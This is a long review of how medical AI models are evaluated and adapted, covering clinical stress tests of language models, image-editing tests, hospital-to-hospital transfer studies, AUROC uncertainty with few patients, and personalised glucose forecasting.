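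The choice of judge doesn't explain that result. GPT-5.4 judged the other five models, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged GPT-5.4. When Opus judged all six, those five models' scores fell by 4 to 7 points, but the ranking stayed the same. Three medical professionals scored 100 changed cases without knowing which model had produced the recommendations. Their majority score matched the judge model's in 69 cases. For surgery, agreement on individual cases was little better than chance, although the averages were almost identical (0.09 and 0.10). The average scores are therefore more trustworthy than the score for any one patient.

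### Surgery edits that don't make sense

The best model scored only 17.2% on changes to surgery, which Turk calls a universal safety blind spot. Surgical history does matter a great deal, because it determines whether a drug is the main treatment or a follow-up to the removal of the tumour. But the reviewers' comments suggest that flawed test cases could explain the low score. Of the 49 surgery cases the reviewers saw, 29 were flagged as medically incoherent by at least one reviewer. For example, the program had inserted a curative operation into the record of a patient whose cancer had already spread, and a model that sensibly ignored the insertion would score 0.

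Excluding the flagged cases doesn't raise the score. Based on the published counts, the other 20 cases average 0.10, whether the language model or the reviewers score them. This somewhat supports the finding, but 20 cases across six models is a very small sample.

Deleting an operation causes a different problem. The program removes the procedure's entry but may leave later notes that mention a "post-op" visit. A model that infers from those notes that the patient had surgery is reading the record correctly but still scores 0. Turk acknowledges this but doesn't measure how often it happens. The low scores can't establish that the models fail to understand surgery unless the program changes every mention of the operation consistently.

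Turk also let the models look up sections of the record instead of receiving it all at once. On 100 surgery cases, five models improved by 2.5 to 20.3 points, and the best reached 27.3%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 5%, although it looked up much the same sections as the others. The improvement may mean that models overlook changes in long records (the median length was about 80,000 characters). But a model that reads only some sections may also see fewer of the notes that contradict the change.

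Another gap in the Causal Sensitivity Score is that it rewards a model for changing its recommendations but never penalises needless changes, so a model that overreacts to everything could pass. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tests for needless changes by rewriting patients' messages in a different tone and keeping only the rewrites that clinicians judged should not change the advice. When the messages sounded uncertain, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether a patient needed a visit fell from 96.0% to 86.6%. A model that never reacts would pass this test, so a good test suite needs both changes that should alter the advice and changes that should not.

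### Do newer models still fail?

The models in these tests are out of date. Gu and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and even GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are several releases old. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the six stress tests or the Causal Sensitivity Score on the leading models of late 2026, so the exact figures should not be applied to them, but related tests do cover newer models.

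*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (November 2026) is the closest study. The researchers erased a lesion from each image and checked whether models still reported it. They also used images that had never contained a lesion.

| Model | Correct when lesion is present | Still reports erased lesion | Reports lesion in lesion-free image |
|---|---|---|---|
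| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.8% | 42.0% | 19.4% |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% |

The three large models are almost equally accurate when the lesion is present, but they differ widely once it has been erased. Google's latest model does better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still reported 51.6% of erased lesions and reported a lesion in 26.7% of lesion-free images. But GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the older GPT-6 Sol, reporting 58.9% of erased lesions against 51.6%.

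As with edited chest X-rays, some of the errors could come from traces left by the editing. MedScope-4B, a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained on edited images, rarely reported lesions that had been erased. This suggests that most of the edited images can be read as lesion-free, or that the model learned to recognise the editing. Either way, late-2026 models still often report a lesion that is no longer visible, and high accuracy on the original images doesn't rule this out.

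Models from earlier in 2026 also changed their answers when they should not have. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026), reversing the order of the images changed 22% of GPT-5.4's answers on one type of MRI scan and 28% on another. Rewording the question changed 14% and 12.5%. Some of these changes might also occur if researchers asked the same question twice. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model scored 55.3% on 2,548 chest X-ray questions, close to the 58.2% of a smaller medical model that had the images. A newer general model, Gemma 4, scored 68.8%.

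Two cases from Mercor, a company that sells test data to AI developers, suggest how text can override an image. In *The Image Was Normal. AI Saw a Heart Attack*, Sinha, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a normal heart tracing from a man with stomach discomfort after a spicy lunch. They ran each model five times. None gave the right answer, and all reported signs of a heart attack.

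The second case was a boy with an infected insect bite who had recently been hiking. All 30 runs recommended treatment for Lyme disease. When the team provided only the image, without the description, 21 of 30 runs chose the right treatment. The models could therefore often interpret the rash correctly, but the hiking history had more influence on their recommendations. Two cases chosen by a company with an interest in finding failures don't show how common such failures are.

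### When people use the answers

All these tests change what a model receives and check what it returns, so they can't show what a person does with the answer. In Bean and colleagues' study, language models identified 95% of medical conditions when given complete descriptions written by doctors. People using the models identified 34%, no better than people without a model. Accuracy on decisions about what to do, such as caring for oneself or going to hospital, fell from 56% when the models were tested alone to 44% when people used them.

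*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses results from that study to divide the gap into steps.

| How the model is used | Conditions identified | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written description, single message | 95% | |
| Patient-written description, single message | 83% | 12 |
| Patient-written messages, conversation | 64% | 19 |
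| A person decides with the model's help | 34% | 30 |

The first two losses, 31 points in all, come from what the paper calls task assumptions, which are that the benchmark's messages and replies resemble those in real use. Developers can check these assumptions by collecting real conversations, and can then improve the benchmark. The last 30 points come from outcome assumptions, which concern what happens after the model replies. Changing the benchmark's questions cannot measure this loss, because the benchmark treats the model's answer as the final decision. In real use, a person may misunderstand the answer, ignore it or pick the wrong one of several suggestions.

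The division is approximate. Raman and colleagues note that the 12 and 19 points could change if they relaxed the assumptions in a different order. The 30 points are the remainder, so they also include any difference between the test conversations and the real ones. The numbers come from a single study, and the team warns that they may not apply elsewhere. Still, in this study, a perfectly realistic set of conversations would have left about half the gap unexplained.

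Another study they discuss shows that people's opinions of a model can also mislead. Health workers preferred notes written with a language model's help, and the model led them to rethink which tests to order. But it did not make them better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them.

Raman and colleagues propose that every benchmark come with a BenchmarkCard, a short form that lists its assumptions. Their card for Bean and colleagues' benchmark lists that three doctors wrote the questions and four others reviewed them, that each question contains all the necessary information in a single message, and that the model's answer counts as the final decision. Someone planning a medical assistant for patients would compare these assumptions with how patients would use it: they write their own messages, may leave things out, ask follow-up questions and decide for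 themselves.

Because a card only makes the gap visible, the paper recommends testing the assumptions in stages before deployment, with behavioural studies or randomised trials for those about outcomes. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that benchmarks should only select candidates for prospective studies. The example card also has no entry for a model's score when key information is missing. For a benchmark with images, the score without them would be easy to add, and a hospital could use it to see how much of the headline figure depends on reading the scan.

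## Adapting a model to a new hospital with few labelled patients

A hospital can try to adapt a model that works badly on its patients. FlatASCEND, which simulates patient records, predicted eICU records much better after half an hour of further training on them, but that training needed no labels. A model that predicts one outcome, such as kidney injury, usually has to be trained on patients whose outcome is known, and a small hospital may have only a few dozen such patients.

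EHRSHOT, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2023, introduced tests for health records that measure how well a pretrained model performs a new task after training on a small number of labelled patients. A hospital with few labelled patients also has to choose between many ways of adapting a model, and has too little data to tell reliably which is best.

### Choosing how much of the model to change

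Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAdapt*, automate this choice. They start with four neural networks trained on bedside monitor signals, such as heart tracings, from MIMIC-III, an older intensive care database. One network is general, and the others specialise in deterioration, circulatory problems and breathing problems. Each converts five minutes of signals into a representation of 512 numbers. The new hospital can then update a network to different degrees:

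| Update | Numbers to learn | Minimum patients with the outcome | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the old classifier, if it predicts the same outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeze the network and fit a new classifier | Classifier only | 4 | 4 |
| Low-rank update (LoRA) | 197,121 | 4 | 8 |
| Retrain the last two layers | 6.3 million | 4 | 8 |
| Retrain the whole network | 26.8 million | 4 | 20 |

A classifier on a frozen network can be as simple as a prototype classifier, which averages the representations of patients with the outcome and of those without it, then checks which average a new patient is closer to. LoRA keeps the network's original weights fixed and adds a correction to some of its matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so adjusting a 512-by-512 matrix takes 8,192 new numbers instead of 262,144. Larger updates can fit the new hospital more closely but are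 more likely to overfit. Retrieval, which bases predictions on the most similar local patients, isn't among AutoAdapt's options, but Wang and colleagues use it as a comparison.

AutoAdapt evaluates complete "recipes". A recipe specifies the network, how to update it, how to sample and weight the patients, and whether to use the signals, the health record or both. These choices interact, since a specialised network may work well when frozen but overfit when retrained.

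AutoAdapt scores each recipe by combining its cross-validated AUROC on the labelled patients with two measures that don't depend on patients' outcomes. The first is the number of medical concepts the old and new tasks share, divided by the total number of distinct concepts across both. The deterioration network's task has nine concepts, including all five in the new "acute deterioration" task, so the overlap is 5/9, or 0.56. For delirium, the overlap with every specialist is zero. The second measure is how easily a simple classifier can tell the old hospital's patients from the new hospital's. The harder this is, the more likely the old network is to suit the new data.

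From these scores, AutoAdapt calculates a weight for each recipe. It then decides how far to trust the weighted combination over a simple default recipe chosen in advance:

prediction = ρ × combined prediction + (1 − ρ) × default prediction

The reliability ρ lies between 0 and 1. It depends on the number of patients with the outcome, how often the combination beats the default when the patients are resampled, and whether a recipe keeps its advantage when any one patient with the outcome is removed. If the evidence is too weak to compare recipes, ρ is 0 and the hospital gets the default.

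### Results on two intensive care databases

The table shows the average AUROC over six tasks in each of two databases. In ALOTT, from a different hospital, every method learned from the same 64 patients, 32 with the outcome and 32 without. In the MIMIC-IV data, each task has only 8 to 30 patients with the outcome. Adaptation uses about a fifth of the patients, including 1 to 6 with the outcome, which leaves 6 to 24 with the outcome for testing.

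| Method | ALOTT | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, new classifier | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| Low-rank update | 0.651 | 0.572 |
| Whole network retrained | 0.655 | 0.560 |
| Retrieval | 0.516 | 0.585 |
| LoraHub, an earlier way to combine adapted models | 0.656 | 0.561 |
| AutoAdapt | 0.701 | 0.877 |

The ALOTT result is plausible because AutoAdapt beat the best alternative by 0.045 and also beat an earlier reference on each of 14 further tasks, by 0.014 to 0.066. However, an AUROC of 0.70 is modest, and Wang and colleagues developed the method partly on this database.

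The MIMIC-IV result is much harder to believe. AutoAdapt had far fewer patients to learn from than in ALOTT, yet its average AUROC was 0.18 higher. For kidney injury, it reached 0.904 after learning from four patients with the outcome, while no other method exceeded 0.508.

### What eight patients with the outcome can show

Small test sets make any such figure uncertain. In 1982, Hanley and McNeil published a formula for the standard error of an AUROC. If A is the AUROC, P the number of patients with the outcome and N the number without it,

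SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Suppose a hospital tests a model on 64 patients, 8 of whom have the outcome, and finds an AUROC of 0.80. The standard error is about 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.61 to 0.99. The model could be nearly perfect or only slightly better than guessing.

Adding patients without the outcome hardly narrows the confidence interval for the AUROC. For each patient with the outcome, the model ranks some share of the patients without it lower, and the AUROC is the average of these shares. With eight patients who have the outcome, the hospital is averaging only eight shares, so the standard error would be 0.094 even if an unlimited number of patients without the outcome made each share exact. To narrow the interval to 0.05 on either side at the same prevalence, the hospital would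 need about 120 patients with the outcome and 840 without.

Choosing a method on the same patients used to evaluate it biases the winner's score upward. A worthless model has a true AUROC of 0.5, but with the hospital's 64 patients, chance moves the measured value up or down by about 0.11. If the hospital tries ten such models and their errors are independent, the best will score 0.67 on average. The best of a hundred will average 0.78. Real candidates tend to make similar errors, so the bias is usually smaller.

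The hospital could choose a method on half the patients and test it on the other half, but the test half would then include only four patients with the outcome, and the standard error would rise to 0.14. Nested cross-validation wastes less data. The hospital holds back a few patients, chooses and fits a method from scratch on the rest, scores the held-back patients, and repeats this until every patient has been held back once. It could also fix the method in advance, based on results at other hospitals, and save all the local test patients for the final score.

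### Can AutoAdapt's MIMIC-IV result be right?

Wang and colleagues ran the final test on patients they had not used to fit the recipes or their weights. They also found that picking the recipe with the best score on the adaptation patients could be worse than sticking to one fixed recipe, which is good evidence for being cautious about small comparisons.

AutoAdapt led by at least 0.16 on all six MIMIC-IV tasks, so chance in the choice of test patients can't explain the result. The performance of its components doesn't easily explain it either. When the team paired each of the four networks with four simple classifiers, the average AUROCs ranged from 0.505 to 0.626. A combination can outperform its parts if they make different mistakes, and AutoAdapt may give a recipe a negative weight, which would make a consistently wrong predictor useful. But AutoAdapt would have to learn how to combine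 the recipes from six or fewer patients with the outcome.

The design of the method could also have favoured these patients. It involved choosing how to convert evidence into weights, whether to allow negative weights, and how strongly to constrain them. Wang and colleagues describe MIMIC-IV as a development benchmark but don't say which results guided these choices. If scores on the test patients did, the 0.877 partly reflects tuning to those patients, even though no test label entered the final fit.

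In the mortality task, the adaptation group contained only one or two deaths, too few for any update in the table of options except reusing an old classifier. By the table's rules, AutoAdapt should usually have kept a simple default, but it scored 0.847, while the fixed strategies scored 0.637 to 0.685. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Averaging over five runs does little to reduce the uncertainty, because all five draw on the same eight deaths.

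The databases that played no part in development are a better test. In MC-MED, an emergency care database, AutoAdapt kept a model based on local health records unless the evidence supported adding the signals. This is sensible, but it means the pretrained networks were less useful there. Until somebody repeats the MIMIC-IV result on new patients, the ALOTT gain is the safer estimate of what AutoAdapt can add.

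### Summaries that work at more than one hospital

A model needs fewer labels from a new hospital if that hospital's data resemble its training data. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) pursue this resemblance in *Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?* with a method called Record2Vec. A language model summarises 48 hours of intensive care measurements in plain text. A second model converts the summary into a list of numbers, and an ordinary predictor learns from those. Neither language model needs retraining. A phrase such as "rising creatinine, started on noradrenaline" should mean the same at every hospital, even if hospitals use different variable names and measure at different intervals.

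Predictors trained on Record2Vec summaries from either MIMIC-IV or HiRID, two intensive care databases, reached an AUROC of 0.72 for deaths in hospital when run at a third hospital system without any labels from there. Methods that feed the raw measurements into an hourly grid fell to 0.50. A predictor trained with Record2Vec on the third system's own data reached 0.89, so the summaries preserved only part of the signal when a predictor was used at a new hospital system.

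The summaries may not account for all of the improvement, since a version that filled in a fixed template instead had AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.71. The summaries had a clearer advantage for predicting length of stay, where the error fell from 0.98 to 0.69 in one transfer and from 0.77 to 0.49 in the other. Within a single hospital system, embedding the raw record directly often worked best, which suggests that summarising removes local details that improve predictions within that system but make them worse elsewhere.

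Ji and colleagues then fine-tuned the transferred predictors on 16 randomly chosen local patients. In several settings, the fine-tuned predictors came close to the performance of a model trained on 36,019 local samples. Choosing so few patients at random needs care when the outcome is rare. If one patient in ten dies, a random sample of 16 includes 1.6 deaths on average, and nearly one in five such samples includes none.

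### Adapting without local labels

*Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes ExtraCare, a method for adapting a model using local records but no local labels. It splits a patient's representation into a part that predicts diagnoses and a remainder that reveals which group of hospitals or period the patient came from. A sparse autoencoder links both parts to medical codes, so a doctor can see what the model treats as transferable and what it treats as local.

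| AUROC for predicting heart failure | eICU, other US regions | OCHIN, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data only | 0.845 | 0.914 |
| ExtraCare | 0.919 | 0.955 |
| Trained on labelled target data | 0.925 | 0.972 |

ExtraCare recovered about nine-tenths of the lost performance in eICU and seven-tenths in OCHIN, a network of more than 2,400 American facilities. These tests involved moving a model between large groups of hospitals or between time periods, which is easier than moving it to one unusual hospital. When Hu and colleagues moved models from primary care to specialised facilities, all methods performed worse, especially at mental health and school-based centres.

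ExtraCare also assumes that patients with the same record have the same chance of a diagnosis in both places. If the new hospital codes heart failure differently, the method has no labels to detect the difference. The hospital still needs some labelled patients to check whether the adaptation worked.

ExtraCare's explanations are promising but lightly tested. Two evaluators with medical training compared them with explanations from an ordinary sparse autoencoder for 25 patients, and preferred ExtraCare's in 64% of judgements.

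### A British COVID-19 model in Vietnam

Hospitals in poorer countries often get models built elsewhere, and missing measurements may be a bigger problem for them than a shortage of labels. *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a British COVID-19 model at two infectious disease hospitals in Vietnam, in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi. The hospitals had 3,431 labelled patients between them, but their registry lacked 11 of the 25 measurements that the full British model used, including C-reactive protein and most white cell counts.

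The team therefore trained a version of the model on the 14 shared measurements. Its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.82 at four British hospital groups, but only 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 in Hanoi. The researchers had set the alert threshold to catch about 85% of COVID-19 cases. In Ho Chi Minh City, the model flagged 91% of the patients with COVID-19 and 86% of those without it.

The study contains enough checks to compare several explanations:

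| Possible cause | Evidence | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Missing measurements | Removing them cost 0.05 to 0.10 in Britain; filling them in from similar British patients added at most 0.013 in Vietnam | Part of the loss |
| Higher prevalence (65% to 75%, against 4% to 12%) | Prevalence alone doesn't change AUROC | Affects probabilities and the share of correct alerts |
| Uncertain labels | Counting only patients with a PCR test in Hanoi gave 0.492 | Not the main cause |
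| Sicker comparison patients | Those without COVID-19 were in intensive care, often with other infections | Probably the largest, but not tested directly |

In Britain, the model had to distinguish people with COVID-19 from everyone else who came to hospital, including people with broken legs, while in Vietnam it had to distinguish them from people with bacterial pneumonia. Recording errors may also have contributed. One haemoglobin reading was 11 g/L, which is barely compatible with life and may be 11 g/dL recorded with the wrong unit.

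Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the British network on the earliest 20% of each hospital's patients, 364 in one and 322 in the other. They also trained a network from scratch on the same patients, and tested on the latest 60%.

| AUROC | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.562 | 0.489 |
| British model, fine-tuned | 0.707 | 0.650 |
| Local model from scratch | 0.664 | 0.662 |

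Fine-tuning helped greatly at both hospitals, but it beat the local model only in Ho Chi Minh City. In Hanoi, the British data added no measurable benefit. Without the local model's results in the last row, transfer would appear to have worked at both hospitals.

### Maternal risk in Nigeria

A study in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies* tested a maternal risk model on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria. The model combines several machine learning methods and was trained on public Asian datasets. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) reports the main results.

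| | Internal test | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Average calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 96% | 75% |

The model's AUROC of 0.865 is higher than many models achieve at the hospital where they were developed, so "fail" is too strong a word for its ranking. Its probabilities are the bigger problem, because they were wrong by 23 percentage points on average and a clinic could not safely act on them. Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was 0.581 (interval 0.430 to 0.732), and the model flagged two-thirds of those who were not high-risk. Yesil describes this as misclassifying two-thirds of diabetic pregnant women, but the top third by glucose is not the same group as women with diabetes, and the figure leaves out those who were at high risk.

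These results don't show how much of the loss came from measurements, prevalence or labels. The researchers reduced all the data to the same few variables, such as age, blood pressure and glucose, so missing variables are unlikely to explain the loss, though clinics may still have measured glucose under different conditions. A different prevalence or definition of "high risk" could have caused much of the calibration error, and recalibration did help. The training data also mattered. On Nigerian women, models had an AUROC of 0.920 when trained on one public source but only 0.816 when trained on another. The women and their labels were presumably the same in both tests, so that gap comes from the Asian training datasets rather than the Nigerian data.

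A second African study had a worse result. In *Predicting complications in hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* (2025), a model for predicting the death of a baby around birth had an AUROC of 0.52 in Ghana. The paper lists several possible reasons, including differences in patients, care and data collection, and weak modelling and missing predictors in the original work. Poor performance in a new country can therefore come from flaws in the original model as well as from differences between the settings.

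### What a fair test should report

A fair test measures performance at different numbers of local labels, starting from zero. Wang and colleagues do this for one ALOTT task, predicting which patients will start a drug to raise blood pressure. When only one labelled patient had the outcome, AutoAdapt always kept the default. With four or more, it beat two fixed methods, and with 32 it reached 0.747. The number of labels should include all the patients a hospital had to check to find those cases. If 5% of patients have the outcome, finding 32 of them takes about 640 labelled patients, not 64.

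The comparison also needs a simple local baseline, such as logistic regression on routine measurements, trained on the same patients. In Ji and colleagues' study, a local model that filled gaps by carrying the last value forward had an AUROC of 0.868 for predicting deaths at the third hospital system. It beat every predictor that had no local training, though it had far more labels than a small hospital would. It would help a hospital to know how many labels the simple model needs to catch up.

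Calibration needs its own check, especially if the model was trained on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. If the real prevalence is 5%, a prediction of 50% from such a model should become 5%. This correction is easy when the hospital knows its prevalence, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate of it. With 8 cases among 64 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 23%. The hospital's existing counts of the outcome may give a better estimate of the intercept than the patients used for adaptation.

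An evaluation should report the worst result as well as the average. A hospital adapts a model once, with the patients it happens to have, and a doctor adapting one to a single person has only that person's data. When Wang and colleagues drew ten different groups of patients, AutoAdapt chose different recipes, even with more cases to learn from. The lowest score among such draws is a better guide to a hospital's risk than the mean. The evaluation should also report the lowest score among patient groups, because the Nigerian average of 0.865 included women for whom the model may have done no better than guessing.

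## Adapting a model to one patient from little data

A glucose sensor takes a reading every five minutes, so a patient who has worn one for a week has about 2,000 readings. But they come from only seven days and perhaps twenty meals, which is little evidence of how one person's body behaves. Researchers who adapt models to individual patients often report one score for all the patients together, and this can make a model look personalised when it isn't.

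### Telling patients apart and telling days apart

Suppose patient A has 90 bad days in 100 and patient B has 10. A model gives A a risk of 90% every day and B a risk of 10% every day. Together they have 100 bad days and 100 good ones, which makes 10,000 pairs of a bad day and a good day. The model correctly orders the 8,100 pairs that combine a bad day for A with a good day for B, and gets the 100 pairs that combine a bad day for B with a good day for A wrong. The other 1,800 pairs tie because both days belong to the same patient. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.90, but within each patient it is 0.50, because the model predicts the same risk on bad days as on good ones.

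Ordering each patient's own days better also barely raises the pooled score. If a better model ordered 70% of same-patient pairs correctly and ordered pairs from different patients as before, the AUROC within each patient would rise from 0.50 to 0.70, but the pooled AUROC would rise only from 0.90 to 0.94. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the AUROC separately for each patient, although the result is very uncertain for a patient with few bad days and can't be calculated for a patient with none.

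DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, showed the problem in real data. They used phone location records to predict stress and happiness in 15 students from one study and 31 people from another. Their personal models had much lower errors than a guess that treated everyone alike. They then compared each model with a guess that the person would be in their own most common state, and called the improvement "user lift":

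user lift = error of the personal guess − error of the model

| Prediction | Error of personal guess | Error of personal model | User lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed day, students | 29.2% | 29.1% | 0.1 |
| Stressed day, second study | 25.2% | 23.4% | 1.8 |
| Happy day, second study | 16.5% | 18.7% | −2.2 |

None of the lifts was significantly above zero, though with so few people a real gain of 1.8 points could easily go undetected. When the models predicted stress level on a scale, they did slightly worse than each person's average (an error of 0.78 against 0.75 for the students). This deficit may not be real, because the team calculated the average from all of a person's days, including the day being predicted, which the models were not given. With 30 days per person, leaving that day out would raise the average's error from 0.75 to 0.78.

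DeMasi and colleagues also reviewed similar studies of mood and stress, and found that about 77% made no comparison with a personal baseline.

### Splitting the data by person or by time

A model can also score well by recognising patients if recordings from the same person are in both the training and the test data. Suppose each volunteer makes 20 voice recordings and has one diagnosis. If researchers split the recordings at random, a network that recognises voices can return the diagnosis it saw for that person in training. To test a model for new patients, they have to keep each person's recordings on one side of the split. A personalised model is meant to use the patient's past, so its data should be split by time, with earlier days for training and later ones for testing.

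*MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 public datasets on type 1 diabetes and provides both kinds of split. When forecasting blood glucose 30 minutes ahead, the best model had an error of 20.1 mg/dL on new patients and 19.7 on patients whose earlier data were in the training set. This small difference isn't evidence that the model benefited from knowing the patient, because the error of simply repeating the last reading also fell by the same 1.8%, from 26.4 to 25.9. That forecast learns nothing from training, so the known patients must have been easier to predict, a possibility Jeffries and colleagues also raise. None of their models was designed to use a patient's earlier data, so the result doesn't show that personalisation can't work.

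### Glucose forecasts against two baselines

A full test of a personalised glucose forecast compares it, on the same patients, with two baselines: a forecast that repeats the last reading, and a model shared by all patients. Recent studies seldom include both. Zghal, Cremona and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients*, trained a network on 380 adults, then on adolescents, and finally on about seven days of data from the target patient, but reported neither baseline. *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics* (2026) fits a few parameters of a glucose and insulin model to each patient and compares the result with the same model using population parameters. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GlucoAgent*, included both baselines but tested only nine people, with normal, prediabetic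 or diabetic blood sugar.

The table gives the root mean squared error 30 minutes ahead, in mg/dL.

| Patients and model | Last reading | Common model | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, MetaboNet-Bench | 26.3 | 20.0 | Not tested |
| Type 1 diabetes, adolescents | Not reported | Not reported | 19.6 |
| Type 1 diabetes, physiological equations | Not reported | 45.9 | 19.5 |
| Nine people, general forecasting model | 20.4 | 18.4 | 17.3 |

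Personal parameters more than halved the error of the physiological equations. But repeating the last reading gave an error of only 26.3 in MetaboNet-Bench, so the equations with population parameters were probably less accurate than using no model. The comparison has the same weakness that DeMasi and colleagues found in mood studies, a baseline that is too easy to beat.

The last row is better evidence. Sun and colleagues gave Chronos-2, a general forecasting model, either the last 12 hours of a person's glucose readings or their full history (median 5.5 days), without retraining it. The longer history cut forecast error by 6% at 30 minutes, 12% at one hour and 18% at two hours, and the four other forecasters they tested also improved. They could test whether the gain is personal by replacing the earlier days with another person's. If the error stayed low, the model would be using general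 information about daily rhythms.

### How many days are enough?

Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, trained a separate network for each of 25 people with type 1 diabetes. They varied the amount of personal data used for training and tested on the same later days each time. The figures are the median patient's mean absolute error in mg/dL.

| Days of personal data | 30 minutes ahead | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
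|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 42.4 |
| 3 | 20.6 | 29.7 | 36.6 |
| 6 | 19.1 | 28.0 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 19.1 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| 15 | 18.3 | 25.8 | 33.1 |
| About 22 | 16.2 | 25.0 | 30.2 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first three days, but the rows of the table also differ in the age of the training data and the number of updates. The shorter periods all start at the beginning of the recording, so the one-day network was trained on data about three weeks older than the test. One day has at most 288 readings, which fit into a single batch, so 60 passes through the data gave that network only 60 updates, while the 15-day network got up to 540. The study has no common model or last-reading forecast for comparison, so it doesn't show when a new patient should switch to a personal model.

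*Personalized Blood Glucose Forecasting from Limited CGM Data Using Incrementally Retrained LSTM* (Shen and Kleinberg, 2025) followed people for longer and retrained each person's network weekly. Among the same 126 people, the 30-minute error fell from 20.2 mg/dL after one week to 15.6 after seven. It was 8.3 after 80 weeks, but only 39 people had that much data. The network predicts all six five-minute steps up to 30 minutes. If the reported error is an average over all six, it isn't comparable with the other models' errors above. Averaged that way, the best MetaboNet-Bench model's error would be 13.2 instead of 20.0.

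Shen and Kleinberg also tried starting from a network trained on someone else's data. They took 20 networks trained on people with long records and gave each new user the one that best predicted their first day. This helped in the first weeks, until networks trained from scratch caught up.

### Partial pooling and fine-tuning

With few days of data, a patient's own average is unreliable, while the group's average ignores what is different about the patient. Partial pooling combines them:

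estimate = w × patient's average + (1 − w) × group average

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of days, σ² is the day-to-day variance within a patient, and τ² is the variance between patients' true averages. The patient's data get more weight when there are more days, when those days vary little, or when patients differ a lot.

Suppose the average glucose in a group is 150 mg/dL, patients' true averages have a standard deviation of 20, and each patient's daily values have a standard deviation of 30. Then σ²/τ² is 900/400, or 2.25. For a patient who averages 190 over three days, the weight w on the patient's own average is 3/5.25, or 0.57, and the estimate is 173. If the average is still 190 after 20 days, w is 0.90 and the estimate is 186. Consecutive days often have similar values, in which case 20 days provide less information than 20 independent days would.

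Over all patients, the expected squared error after three days is 400 for the group average, 300 for the patient's own average and 171 for partial pooling. But a patient whose true average is more than about 33 mg/dL from the group's would do better with their own average than with partial pooling. If true averages follow a bell curve, this applies to about one patient in ten.

Fine-tuning does something similar for neural networks. The less developers adjust the common model on one patient's data, the closer it stays to the group. They usually choose how much to adjust it by trial and error, whereas w is calculated from the variances. Zghal and colleagues found that training on a single adolescent's data alone gave poor forecasts, and that starting with adults' data worked better than starting with only other adolescents' data. *A Review on Machine Learning Approaches for the Prediction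 of Glucose Levels* (2026) describes a study in which fine-tuned population models were best for most participants, but concludes that the choice between individual and population models depends on the amount and quality of data and how researchers split the data.

### A personal forecast is not a personal treatment effect

Suppose a man's insulin pump gives 2 extra units whenever his glucose starts to climb, which reduces the rise over the next hour from 60 mg/dL to 40. When his glucose is steady, the pump gives no extra insulin and his glucose stays steady. A model trained on his records will correctly forecast a rise of 40 mg/dL after extra insulin. But if he uses the model to choose a dose, insulin will appear to raise his glucose.

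Zhang and colleagues tested for this by adding a 2-unit dose to records in which glucose was at least 180 mg/dL. The forecast should fall or stay the same.

| Model | Forecasts in the expected direction |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 1% |
| GRU | 11% |
| Transformer | 41% |
| Convolutional network | 71% |
| Same network, trained to agree with physiological equations | 85% |
| Physiological equations alone | 100% |

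The GRU, a network that processes readings in sequence, had the lowest median error at 30 and 60 minutes when complete insulin records were available. Yet its glucose forecast typically rose after extra insulin in about nine cases out of ten. The equations avoid this error because their form doesn't allow insulin to raise glucose, so their perfect score on this test isn't evidence that they have the right effect for a particular person. In repeated fits to resampled days, the estimated strength of a person's insulin response was much less stable than the estimate of their usual glucose level.

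More days of data from the same pump would make the forecast more precise without correcting the error. An automated pump bases its doses largely on recorded glucose, so the reasons for its doses are easier to recover than those for a doctor's. But if it always gives the same dose in the same situation, the records don't show what a different dose would have done. *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine* argues more generally that more complex algorithms can't solve many of the problems facing personalised care.

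### Trials in one patient and simulated patients

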